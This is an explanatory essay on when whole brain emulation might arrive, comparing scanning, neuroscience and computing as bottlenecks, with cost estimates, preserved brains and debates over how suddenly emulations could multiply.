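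Suppose the industrial effort starts in 2030, neuroscience takes 25 years, and hardware becomes affordable in 2050. A ten-year scanning project finishes in 2040, so emulation arrives in 2055, when the neuroscience is ready. Now suppose scanning takes 40 years because nobody will buy enough microscopes until they become much cheaper. Emulation then arrives in 2070, when scanning finishes, and computers have had 20 years to improve since becoming affordable. Sandberg's model produces a scanning project that long in only about one run in 740.

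In his published results, all three technologies were ready by 2064 in half of the successful scenarios. If scanning were delayed until 2064 in every successful scenario, it would come last in at least half of them.

| Scanning ready | Scenarios in which scanning is last | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2041 on average, as in the model | 8% | 2064 |
| 2053 | At least 25% | About 2064 |
| 2064 | At least 50% | 2064 |
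| 2080 | At least 75% | 2080 |

Delaying scanning until 2064 would leave the median where it was, but it would eliminate every earlier arrival.

Sandberg suggested adding a scanning budget to the model, and cost trends allow a rough version. Automated tracing and proofreading might cut the Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse connectome to $0.36–0.63 billion, which scales up to $0.9–1.5 trillion for a human one. The richest projects in the model had $1 billion to spend on computers. If the cost of a connectome halves every 5.3 years, as it has for small animals since 1986, a human one will come within that budget between 2077 and 2081, and scanning would be last in roughly 70% or more of scenarios. If the cost halves every nine months, as in the fastest projection, this will happen in 2032 or 2033, and scanning is rarely last. Schons gives a lower estimate of about $100 billion for the first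 human connectome. At the slower rate, that would fall to $1 billion in about 2060, and scanning would be last in roughly 40% or more of scenarios.

A government might pay far more than $1 billion. With a budget of $100 billion, the scan would become affordable between 2042 and 2046 even at the higher starting cost and the slow rate, and scanning would probably be the last technology to arrive in fewer than a quarter of scenarios. Whether scanning arrives last therefore depends at least as much on the funder's budget as on improvements in microscopes.

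This calculation has the same weaknesses as the model, which Sandberg described as mostly a combination of his own guesses. It also treats the dates as more independent than they are. Good scans should speed up neuroscience, as he pointed out, so a long delay in scanning would probably delay neuroscience too.

### Why the order matters

If hardware comes last, people should have plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would come first.

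If neuroscience comes last, emulation could take society by surprise. Sandberg imagined a sudden breakthrough after the field had seemed stuck for so long that nobody thought it worth watching. By then, computers might be powerful enough to run many emulations from the start.

If scanning is the last technology to arrive, computers might be plentiful, but there might be very few scanned brains to use as templates. This case should be easier to notice than a breakthrough in neuroscience, because scanning a human brain would probably take thousands of microscopes and a large workforce.

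In the model, emulation tended to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience was the last technology to be ready than when hardware was. This is partly because Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning and neuroscience would start by 2044, so the result isn't good evidence that a surprise would come early.

### Computers may already be fast enough

Hardware arrived last in most of Sandberg's scenarios, but that now looks less likely. He took the computing requirements from the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a level 5 emulation would need 10²² operations per second. They expected $1 billion to buy that much computing power between 2022 and 2049, depending on which price trend continued. For level 4 they estimated 10¹⁸ operations per second, which they expected the same sum to buy between 2008 and 2023.

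More recent estimates for level 5 are much lower. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, starts from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for neurons with five compartments each. Most of those operations update synapses that are receiving no signal. The memo estimates that updating each synapse only when a signal arrives would reduce the total to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, even with learning rules included.

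Memory would then be the tighter limit. Holding the state of every synapse would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to rent. The memo puts the world's stock of AI processors at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Schons similarly estimates that a human brain made of the simplest digital neurons would need 20,000 processors, but he expects them to spend most of their time moving data.

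Nobody has run a simulation of this kind at full speed, and by the 2008 estimates a level 6 emulation would need about a thousand times as much computing power as level 5. But if level 5 is enough, a rich company could probably buy the hardware now. The last technology to arrive would then be either scanning or neuroscience. Scanning was last in about a fifth of the scenarios in which hardware wasn't, or a quarter with the older computing data.

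### Scanning or neuroscience?

One argument for scanning being the bottleneck is that the physical work has to be repeated for each person. Somebody has to cut, stain and image more than a litre of tissue every time, and better software can't remove the cutting and staining. By contrast, the rules by which neurons respond and change should mostly carry over from one brain to another, so researchers would have to work them out only once.

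In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that the most likely limits on emulation were computing power and the money to build large automated scanning facilities. They also argued that money would solve a scanning shortage fairly easily, because a funder could buy more machines. Money is less effective at closing a gap in understanding.

These two claims are compatible. Scanning could stay slow for decades because nobody funds it, then speed up quickly once somebody does. That money might come late because, as the roadmap suggests, large investors would probably want to see the key technologies demonstrated first. Scanning would then come last, but only because investors had waited for neuroscientists to solve the fundamental problems on small brains before paying to scan a human one.

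The worm C. elegans is the best precedent for neuroscience arriving last, after scanning and computing. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and according to Schons, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. Forty years later, no one has faithfully emulated it. The fly may be following the same course, since its wiring has been fully mapped but its best-known model covers only parts of feeding and grooming.

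Still, the worm is easy to scan because it is so small, and it is unusually hard to record. Schons explains that a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own diameter every second, and that no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body makes. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly map, so there is far more to scan, but the number of rules to learn probably doesn't grow nearly as much. The worm shows that a wiring map isn't enough, but it is little evidence of whether scanning or recording will take longer for a human.

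Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "fundamental asymmetry" between mapping a brain's wiring and recording its activity. To map wiring, researchers can fix dead tissue and take as long as they like to image it, but they can record activity only in a living animal. No method has recorded the activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

| Animal | Best coverage in a single recording |
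|---|---|
| Worm | About half of the neurons if held still, under a third if moving freely |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | About a million neurons, or roughly 1% |
| Human | Tiny volumes, in hospital patients |

Most recordings that cover many neurons sample each one only 1 to 30 times a second, too slowly to catch every pulse. They usually last minutes or hours.

Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion data points per second. He puts today's best rate at about a million per second, up a thousandfold in 40 years. At that pace, a full human recording is about 95 years away. But he also says today's best method samples a million cells 20 times a second, which is 20 million data points per second. Using that figure for today's rate implies faster past growth and puts a full recording about 55 years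 away. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that physical limits might stop the trend before then.

A human emulation may not need such a recording if researchers can infer each neuron's behaviour from the scan, using what they learn from small animals. Schons considers this approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored, and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data a mammal's brain would require. If the approach works, slow progress in recording would matter much less. But emulation would then depend on a method that is still unproven, whereas scanning a human brain mostly requires making existing methods cheaper and more reliable.

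Some researchers therefore want the field to change its priorities. At the Foresight Institute workshop in 2023, Randall Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argued that working out the model behind the data should take priority over collecting more. He particularly worried about small errors accumulating and the huge number of possible parameter combinations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), by contrast, names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. That shortage covers data on both wiring and activity, so it doesn't settle which of the two will come last.

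### Why the rules for learning are hard to measure

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that slower processes in the brain depend on more complicated chemistry and that researchers know less about them. A neuron's immediate response to its inputs takes milliseconds, and decades of experiments support the equations for it. Temporary changes in the strength of a synapse last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Lasting changes build up over minutes or hours, and the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones over days or weeks.

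Most brain models so far include only the fast processes. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory.

To measure a learning rule, researchers would need to see how particular synapses change over hours or days in an animal behaving normally. The microscopes that show synapses in enough detail require dead tissue, so they can capture each synapse only once. Neurons in a dish are easier to observe repeatedly, but they receive artificial signals and may not change as they would in a brain. Researchers have rules that reproduce the results of these laboratory experiments, but they don't know whether the rules hold for natural activity.

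Getting the brain's learning rules slightly wrong could change the person. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and losing sleep disrupts memory storage. An emulation with small errors in its learning rules might therefore be coherent at first but gradually drift away from the original, as a person might during a long course of a drug.

The memo describes one way to collect the missing data. A laboratory would grow a neuron of a known type for one to three months, stimulate it in a defined way, fix it after a set time and record its molecular state. The recording destroys the neuron, so each experiment shows only one moment. At $30–100 per experiment, a million of them would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, including equipment. The author puts the cost of an optimised human scan at $4 billion. Collecting the data could therefore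 cost far less than the scan or more than twice as much, depending on how many experiments are needed, which nobody knows. These figures are very rough, and the author produced them largely with the help of an AI model.

Computer simulations of the chemistry could replace some of the experiments. One simulation tracked about 1,000 molecules in a single synaptic spine and took about 2,400 processor-core hours to cover ten seconds of biological time. The memo's author estimates that with present algorithms a simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, although it would record the whole process and better algorithms might lower the cost.

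Discoveries in neuroscience could also make the scan take longer. Schons worries that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. If each imaging pass showed four, 200 labels would take 50 passes. The memo's optimistic estimate for one pass over a human brain is 16,000 microscope-years, so 50 passes would take 800,000 microscope-years. A team that scanned a brain before knowing which labels mattered might have to start again with another brain.

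### Current forecasts

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years if somebody invests about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, and either could cost ten times as much. His forecast for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to about 2100. It is for a generic brain, without any particular person's memories.

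It also requires cheaper connectomes, because at current equipment prices the first human connectome alone would cost more than he expects to pay for the entire first emulation.

Sandberg's median of 2064 falls in the earlier half of this range, but the two forecasts aren't independent. Both rely on personal judgement, and Schons consulted Sandberg. The 2008 roadmap relied mainly on computing trends to forecast a date before 2050 if level 5 models were enough. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) is vaguer, forecasting the brain function of a small animal in the next several years and a human emulation possibly "in our lifetime".

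The next large test for scanning is mapping a whole mouse brain. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that researchers expect this to take another 10 to 15 years. Schons sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. If the slower estimate is right, his dates for emulating a mouse will be hard to meet.

Much earlier dates rest on assumptions that have not held up well so far. At the 2023 Foresight Institute workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a scan showing every synapse could take one year and cost less than $100 million, and that the type of AI behind language models could learn to interpret the result. More than three years later, there is no complete map of even a mouse brain, and the memo's low estimate for a human scan is 40 times his figure.

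### Would advanced AI shorten the wait?

Schons doubts that AI will bring his dates forward by much. AI may greatly speed up individual steps, but the process has dozens of them, many have to happen in order, and the slowest involve living or chemically treated tissue. Researchers also spend years learning laboratory skills that nobody has fully written down.

The memo considers a more extreme case, in which AI able to do most human intellectual work arrives tomorrow and soon becomes much more capable than people. Tracing and proofreading would cost almost nothing, and the AI could design better experiments. Even so, the author expects the first human emulation to take about a year or longer. Six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and somebody spent about $10 billion on equipment.

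The delay comes from steps that must happen in sequence. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. The team would need at least some of the rules from those experiments before it could judge a mouse emulation, and it would want a successful mouse emulation before destroying a human brain. If each round of building and testing took two months, a few failures would take up most of a year. Checking long-term learning could take longer still, because observing a month of learning in a real mouse takes a month.

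The memo's plan for then scanning a human brain in one year uses 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. The number of workers is plausible, since 1.2 million blocks of tissue at an hour and a half of work each come to about 900 full-time jobs. The microscopes are a bigger problem, because manufacturers now make a few hundred of the relevant types each year, and the scan would need decades of that output. Finishing the scan in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes.

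The plan also depends on a microscope that doesn't exist yet. The memo allows 6.5 hours to image each cubic millimetre, but the LICONN microscope covered less than a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in that time. With 16,000 microscopes and a one-year deadline, each cubic millimetre would have to be imaged in about five days, and LICONN as published needs 285. An AI would therefore have to develop and test a much faster microscope before the year of scanning could begin, or direct the construction of a vast number of slow ones. The memo's "year or more" looks reasonable as a minimum for destructive scanning, and six months looks very optimistic.

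This isn't a physical limit on every possible method, though. The author doubts that even a superintelligent AI could scan a living brain, partly because several petabytes of data would have to leave the head without damaging it. That reason is weak, because a channel carrying 10¹² bits per second could move three petabytes in about seven hours, and Freitas's proposed fibre network would be a million times faster. Getting sensors to every synapse without harming the brain is harder, and no known method comes close to doing it.

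If AI speeds up thinking much more than laboratory work, the remaining delay will come mostly from physical tasks. Scanning would then be a stronger candidate for the last technology to arrive than it is today, but experiments on living neurons are also slow physical work. The memo's author leaves open which would take longer.

The date of emulation may therefore depend more on when human-level AI arrives than on any trend in microscopes. The memo's author expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, between 2031 and 2036, which is more than a decade before Schons's date for a human emulation. Clark (2025), in *Brain uploading by October 2028*, reports that in the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, brain uploading is an emerging technology by April 2028 and exists by October 2028. The memo's author considers six months about the shortest possible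 time for the whole project, even with superintelligent help and no failures.

The memo's author thinks that without such help, it is very unlikely that anyone will scan a whole human brain before human-level AI arrives. Spending as much on emulation as companies now spend on AI could change that, but the author doesn't expect anyone to spend that much.

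## Could scans or preserved brains that already exist make emulation arrive suddenly?

Existing scans can't make human emulation arrive suddenly, because the largest detailed image of human brain tissue covers less than a millionth of a brain. Preserved brains could, but only if scanning becomes cheap before neuroscientists learn to turn a scan into a working model.

The worry is older than any of the fly maps. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggested that learning to model small units of the brain before anyone built human-level AI could bring "a sharp transition to an upload-dominated world". The version that depends on stored brains has three premises:

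1. Scans of human brains accumulate over the years, or at least brains that somebody could scan.
2. The knowledge needed to turn a scan into a working model arrives later.
3. By then, computers can run far more than one emulation.

If all three are true, emulations of many different people could start within a short time. All three can be true at once because scanning and modelling are largely independent problems, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, so one can advance while the other is stuck.

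Emulating many different people requires a stock of scans or scannable brains, while running many copies of one person requires only a single scan and spare computing power. The part of the conclusion about templates therefore depends much more on the first premise.

### Images that already exist

The brain images finished so far cover whole small animals and fragments of mammal brains. A human template would require more than a million samples the size of the largest fragment, all from the same person and joined at the edges, so no advance in neuroscience could turn the existing images into one.

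The core of the argument is sound, though, because researchers can extract more from an old scan as knowledge improves. In 2019, Scott Emmons's laboratory in New York used the electron micrographs behind the original worm map, some of them more than forty years old, to produce a revised wiring diagram with connections that the first tracing had missed. Researchers had imaged the female fly's brain by 2018, and software developed afterwards predicted from those images which transmitter each neuron releases.

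Researchers can also use the mammal fragments to train methods for tracing neurons and predicting activity from wiring. The fragments could also contribute to a generic emulation, but only if they covered far more brain regions than they do now.

An old scan can't supply what it didn't record. Schons argues that any viable emulation needs the wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems such as hormones. If neuroscientists discover in 2060 that an emulation needs the positions of fifty particular proteins, a scan made in 2045 without labelling them might be useless. The argument for a sudden arrival relies on early scans, which are the most likely to lack something essential.

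Money is a bigger obstacle to accumulating human scans. Estimates for the first one range from $4 billion to more than $1 trillion, and a funder who paid for ten before anyone had emulated a mouse would have only images, with no proven way to turn them into emulations. Medical researchers might still want human connectomes, for example to compare healthy brains with diseased ones, so a cheap enough scan would find buyers who had no interest in emulation. Unless scans become that cheap, there will probably be few or no complete human scans waiting for a breakthrough in neuroscience.

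### A brain kept as slices

Kenneth Hayworth, who developed a tape-collecting brain slicer with Jeff Lichtman at Harvard, proposed an intermediate option in which a machine would cut the whole brain into ultrathin slices and store them on tape as a library. Researchers could then image the slices when they had the money, and again years later with a better microscope.

This would separate the cutting from the much slower imaging. Slicing a 1.2-litre brain would take about 20,000 machine-years at GridTape's 0.16 cubic millimetres a day, or about 2,300 at the 1.44 cubic millimetres a day that present cutting techniques might reach if combined. Imaging the same brain with the fastest projected electron microscopes would take 490,000 microscope-years, 24 to 215 times as long as the slicing. A project could therefore finish a library of slices decades before anyone could afford to image it.

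If the slices were 3 millimetres square and 40 nanometres thick, the library would hold about 3.3 billion of them. At 5 millimetres of tape per slice, the tape would be nearly 17,000 kilometres long. The slices would have to stay flat, clean and in order for decades.

Nobody has built a library of a whole human brain, so this stock contains only small samples. Even a complete library couldn't be used as a template until somebody had imaged every slice. It would help most if microscopes became cheap while slicing stayed slow. If imaging were slow and slicing quick, sliced brains would have little advantage over whole ones, because both would have to wait for imaging. Tissue is also stained before it is cut, which limits what later researchers can add. They can apply some antibodies to finished slices, but tissue prepared for an electron microscope has often lost the features that the antibodies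 recognise.

### Brains in storage

Preserving a brain costs tens of thousands of dollars, a tiny fraction of even the lowest estimate for a scan. So preserved brains are the only one of the three stocks that could plausibly contain hundreds or thousands of people by the time emulation works.

Most people who have arranged preservation in the hope of revival chose cryonics. After legal death, a team cools the body, replaces much of the blood with chemicals that prevent ice from forming, and stores the body or just the head at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196 °C. If the chemicals reach all the tissue in time, the tissue solidifies like glass instead of freezing. Cryonics organisations worldwide hold somewhat more than 500 people. The method uses no chemical fixatives, so proteins and other molecules may remain closer to their living state. Some customers hope that doctors will one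 day revive the original body.

The protective chemicals used in cryopreservation draw water out of the brain and shrink it, which squeezes the cells together and makes the wiring needed for emulation hard to trace in electron microscope images. Delay after death does more damage, because clots that form within hours can block the vessels that should deliver the chemicals, and the regions those vessels supply then freeze with ice crystals. The quality of preservation must vary a lot between people who died in a hospital with a team standing by and people whom nobody found for a day.

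Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation sacrifices the possibility of biological revival to protect the brain's structure. Robert McIntyre and the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy introduced it in 2015. They pumped the blood vessels full of glutaraldehyde, which links proteins together within minutes and stops decay. They then replaced the water with concentrated ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, and cooled the brain to −135 °C. Because the fixative had locked the cells in position, the antifreeze could enter slowly enough to avoid the shrinkage. Electron microscope images of a rabbit's brain and later a pig's showed intact synapses. The method won both prizes offered by the Brain Preservation Foundation, which Hayworth heads.

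The animals were under anaesthetic when the procedure began, so their brains had no time to deteriorate. Few if any human brains have been preserved under equally good conditions, which would normally require a planned death. The largest collections of human brains are older and more crudely preserved. The University of Southern Denmark, for example, keeps almost 9,500 in formalin, from psychiatric patients who died between 1945 and 1982. Pathologists removed those brains after death and let the fixative soak in from the outside, so the deep tissue had plenty of time to decay. Probably few of them still hold a traceable connectome, though someone would have to examine them to be sure.

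In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists about whether a well-preserved brain would contain the person's memories. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The respondents did not agree on which structures matter or how finely a scan would have to resolve them. The median respondent gave a probability of around 40% that memories could in principle be extracted from a static map of a brain's structure, and a similar probability that an emulation could be built from a preserved brain.

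That is much higher than most people would guess, but well short of confidence. The question was about what is possible in theory with a brain preserved about as well as anyone knows how, so the figure for a typical cryonics patient should be lower. Respondents were estimating something nobody has tried, even in a worm. Some of the people who wrote the survey work in brain preservation, which is a reason to read the questions' wording carefully, but it doesn't explain why several hundred other scientists answered as they did. Respondents also put the first human emulation at around 2125, about sixty years later than the median in Sandberg's model. If they are right, today's preserved brains would have to stay in storage for a century.

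Preserved brains might also not suit the scanning method that is eventually used. Protein barcodes won't work on them, because only living neurons can make the barcodes. Expansion microscopy needs tissue that can loosen and stretch. Glutaraldehyde preserves tissue well because it cross-links it heavily, but this cross-linking hinders expansion and makes it harder for antibodies to bind. Laboratories could probably adapt their chemistry if they had a reason to, but they would need to test each adaptation on brains preserved in the same way.

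### How long after the map does the model come?

The second premise, that knowledge arrives after the scans, has two test cases. The worm strongly supports it, because researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years and still haven't produced a faithful emulation.

The wiring diagram omitted much of what researchers needed, often including whether a connection excites or inhibits. Most of the worm's neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than the all-or-nothing pulses found in a mammal's cortex, so modellers couldn't use the usual equations. In 2023, Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 20,000 pairs of neurons. The responses differed considerably from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons were signalling through chemicals released outside synapses. A better-funded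 effort might have run this experiment sooner. The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, has relied largely on volunteers.

The fly looks quite different at first. Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley published their simulation of feeding and grooming in October 2024, at the same time as the map it used. They gave more than 120,000 neurons the same threshold rule. The map provided the number of synapses in each connection, and software had predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The only number left to choose freely was the effect of a single synapse.

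The researchers tested the model's predictions by switching the corresponding neurons on or off in real flies, and roughly nine in ten were correct. Shuffling the model's connection strengths changed its activity considerably. This is the most useful result for scanning, because it suggests that the model's accuracy depended on the measured wiring and not on the simple rule alone.

The model left out the body, hormones and neuropeptides, electrical connections between neurons, and all differences between neuron types. Unlike a living fly's neurons, its neurons did not fire until stimulated. Feeding and grooming also suit such a model because only a few synapses separate the sensory neurons from the muscles involved.

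Claims about emulated flies became bolder in 2026. In March, Eon Systems, a company that Shiu had joined, released a video of the simulated brain connected to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. The map behind it covers only the brain, without the nerve cord that coordinates a fly's legs. The team therefore had to choose output neurons and connect them to movement routines that came with the body, so the walking is not evidence about the scan. The engineer who connected the male fly map to Doom in September made the same kind of choice. Neither demonstration has shown the full range of a typical fly's behaviour or the memories of the individual fly that was scanned.

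So brain maps do come before good models, as the argument requires. But the knowledge needed to turn maps into good models has so far arrived gradually. Models can reproduce sugar feeding before they can reproduce courtship, and a model with crude neurons works before one with accurate neurons. If this continues through fish and mice, people will see partial emulations for years before a human one.

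The last step could still feel abrupt, because a human emulation that can't hold a conversation earns nothing, while a slightly better one might do a professional's job. An emulation also copies a design that already works, so its builders don't have to invent intelligence gradually. Steady progress in fidelity could therefore produce almost no economic effect for decades and then a very large one. How quickly the effect would grow depends on how many emulations existing computers could run.

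### How much computing power would be waiting?

The case for the third premise comes from an argument about AI. Several researchers had claimed that once computers as powerful as a human brain became cheap, human-level AI would follow within about two decades, and so before 2060. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if software were harder to develop than hardware.

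Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their reasoning. Since 1970, computers had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg attributed this to steps that must happen in sequence. Important insights are rare, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next, so ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten.

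AI has gained more from raw computing power since 2010 than this suggests, but the argument about surplus doesn't depend on that history. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level system will run on the largest machine its builders can afford, with no capacity left for extra copies. Growth then follows the supply of computers. If software comes last, hardware will already exceed what is needed, so the builders can immediately run many copies or very fast ones. The arrival is therefore either early and gradual or late and abrupt. Sandberg found it hard to make a coherent case for a late, gradual arrival.

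He applied the same reasoning to brain emulation, with neuroscience in place of software. He suggested working harder on scanning and the relevant neuroscience now, so that both would be ready before computers were and there would be no surplus.

In his 2014 model, Sandberg estimated the surplus by calculating how many emulations $1 million of computing would run at natural speed when emulation first became possible in each scenario. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price would start to compete with human workers.

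When hardware came last, the answer was always between 0.001 and 1. This follows from the set-up, in which a project with a budget between $1 million and $1 billion could only just afford enough hardware for one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the densest half of the scenarios stayed below 1,000, but a quarter reached several billion and a tenth reached 10¹⁶, which is over a million emulations for every person alive.

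Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take the extreme cases, and there are good reasons for doubt. They occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple, the breakthrough comes after computers have improved for many decades, and the price of computing follows the most optimistic curves. With his older set of computing data, the typical surplus was about the same but the extremes were smaller. The model also ignored the cost of electricity. In most scenarios an emulation needed more power than a living brain, and in some it needed more than the world's electricity production, which would prevent anyone from running a second copy however cheap the chips were.

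Current hardware offers hardly any surplus capacity for emulation. By the 2026 memo's estimates, all the AI processors on Earth at the end of the year could run 1,000 to 4,000 emulations at natural speed. One emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 processors, which would cost $250 million to $1 billion at about $25,000 each. At that price, $1 million would buy 0.001 to 0.004 of an emulation, which is close to the bottom of the range in Sandberg's hardware-limited scenarios.

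The surplus would then depend on how long the other technologies took. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the memo's estimate is right:

| If the first emulation works in | Emulations per $1 million of hardware |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.001–0.004 |
| 2048 | 2–8 |
| 2064 | 500–2,000 |

The date in the middle row is close to Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and the date in the last row is the median in Sandberg's model. If emulation arrived in the late 2040s, emulations would already be cheap enough to compete for some jobs, but a huge number wouldn't appear suddenly. By the 2060s, a company with $1 billion could start with roughly a million emulations. These figures would be lower if chip prices fell more slowly, and about a thousand times lower if emulation turned out to need the chemistry of level 6.

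### What would the first team do with it?

The builders could also create a surplus by making the emulation more efficient. Hanson expected this in a 2008 debate with Shulman, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist James Miller. He thought the first successful team would start with as much fidelity as it could afford, then simplify the emulation one step at a time, checking that it stayed sane. He expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily and further savings to come more slowly. A thousandfold saving, for example, would cut the cost of an emulation's hardware from $500 million to $500,000.

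Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the brain works. He argued that a team with that much understanding could also improve the emulated minds, which would then no longer be ordinary people in software.

Hanson still expected a fairly orderly transition. Nobody would put $1 trillion into a project with a 1% chance of success, but dozens of groups would try once an attempt cost less than $1 billion. With so many competitors and so few approaches, the leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead. It would start selling emulations when they cost less than the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan. Getting regulatory approval and reorganising workplaces would take further months or years. He expected the economy to settle into much faster growth, without any one group taking control of it.

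If computing were the last obstacle, according to Miller, a group with $300 million could rent perhaps $3 billion worth of spare hardware for a thousand hours, long enough to prove that its emulation worked. The emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one, and it would be useless as a worker. But everyone would know that computers were getting cheaper, so governments and investors would have years to react. Miller didn't find this reassuring, because he expected the reaction to include a military race.

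Shulman thought the decisive factor was that emulations could work on improving emulations. He wrote s for the accumulated knowledge, measured in years of research, h for the amount of hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware could run. Efficiency depends on knowledge, so:

rate of growth of s = h × e(s)

Better efficiency means more researchers, who then find further improvements. In Shulman's equation, with h fixed, ten times the hardware makes every step happen ten times as fast but leaves the sequence of steps the same. This differs slightly from his claim that progress could be steady at one level of hardware and explosive at ten times that level. If efficiency was going to double every year, it would double about every five weeks instead. If the improvements were going to run out after a hundredfold gain, they still would, only sooner, because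 the total gain depends on the unknown function e(s).

Hanson objected that a team that employs its own emulations as researchers gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out, so its research isn't really cheaper than anyone else's. Shulman replied that a team with sole knowledge of the method would get a far better return on research than its rivals, and would lose that advantage as soon as it started selling. He also thought governments would seize the technology before a private company got very far. Hanson's objection holds in a market where several groups have emulations to sell, but Shulman's reply holds while the method stays secret, which Hanson himself estimated could be about a year. That might be long enough if the surplus were sufficiently large.

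A scan of one competent worker could be enough to start much faster economic growth. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) explained that today's economy grows slowly because people take much longer to raise and train than machines take to build. If a company could train one worker and copy the result millions of times, he thought the economy might double every month or week, instead of about every 15 years.

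### Which order of arrival allows a sudden start?

The three possible orders give different answers for copies and for templates.

| Last to arrive | Copies at the start | Templates at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Few, then growing as computers get cheaper | Possibly many, but with little to run them on |
| Neuroscience | Possibly millions | As many as somebody has already scanned, with preserved brains to follow |
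| Scanning | Possibly millions | One, then more as scanning capacity grows |

Both numbers can jump at once only if neuroscience comes last. Scanners and surplus computing power would already exist, and the only missing piece would be knowledge, which could be applied to every scan as soon as someone had it. Even then, the number of templates would jump only if someone had built the scanners and had a reason to use them on people. At $4 billion per scan, scanning all 500 or so brains in cryonic storage would cost $2 trillion, so there would be no sudden wave of scans. If the price had fallen to $10 million, the total would be $5 billion, which a single rich company could pay.

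A true scanning bottleneck would rule out a sudden arrival. Suppose the first successful project builds just enough microscopes to scan one human brain in a year. It would have one template after the first year and two after the second. If worldwide capacity then doubled every two years, scanning 500 brains would take about 15 years. Preserved brains would not speed this up, because they would only add to the number of brains waiting for the same scarce microscopes.

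This is the late but gradual case that the 2010 argument seemed to rule out. Shulman and Sandberg considered hardware and software. Reusing software costs almost nothing, while scanning another person costs much more. Emulations could therefore multiply very quickly while the number of different people among them rose by one or two a year.

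## Would scarce scanning limit the number of people emulated, or the number of copies?

Scarce scanning would limit the number of different people among the emulations. The number of copies depends on computers, so it could still be very large. Each limit has its own formula:

templates = scanning plants × brains per plant per year × years of scanning

most copies at once = chips available ÷ chips per emulation

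A scanning plant here means a full set of microscopes, with the laboratories and staff to keep them supplied with tissue. Building another plant raises the number of people emulated but doesn't change the total number of copies. The average number of copies per person therefore rises as scanning gets scarcer.

### What one copy needs

The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 processors per emulation comes mainly from the memory required. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the 2026 memo allows 32 bytes for each, half of them for learning, which comes to about 5 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes, and also deleting the weakest synapses reduces it to about 2. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 of them, which the memo rounds to a central figure of 20,000. Keeping every synapse at the lower precision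 would take about 40,000 chips, and deleting most synapses might reduce that to 10,000. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing that many synapses.

Because memory determines how many chips are needed, the chips would have some processing power to spare. The same 20,000 chips could run an emulation at up to about five times natural speed, so 5,000 emulations could do the thinking of 25,000 people. Ten times natural speed looks out of reach, because the model updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. At that speed, each update would have to finish in 10 microseconds, and the neurons alone take about 11. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson puts the typical speed at 1,000 times human speed, which would require very different hardware.

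### A worked example

Suppose one plant with 16,000 microscopes scans one brain a year. The parts for the microscopes would cost $1–2 billion, although comparable instruments would cost up to $4 billion at today's prices. Suppose also that the world has AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s, as it would by the end of 2027 according to one forecast. If each emulation needs the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, those chips could run 5,000 emulations. After three years the plant would have scanned three brains, and the chips could run about 1,700 copies of each.

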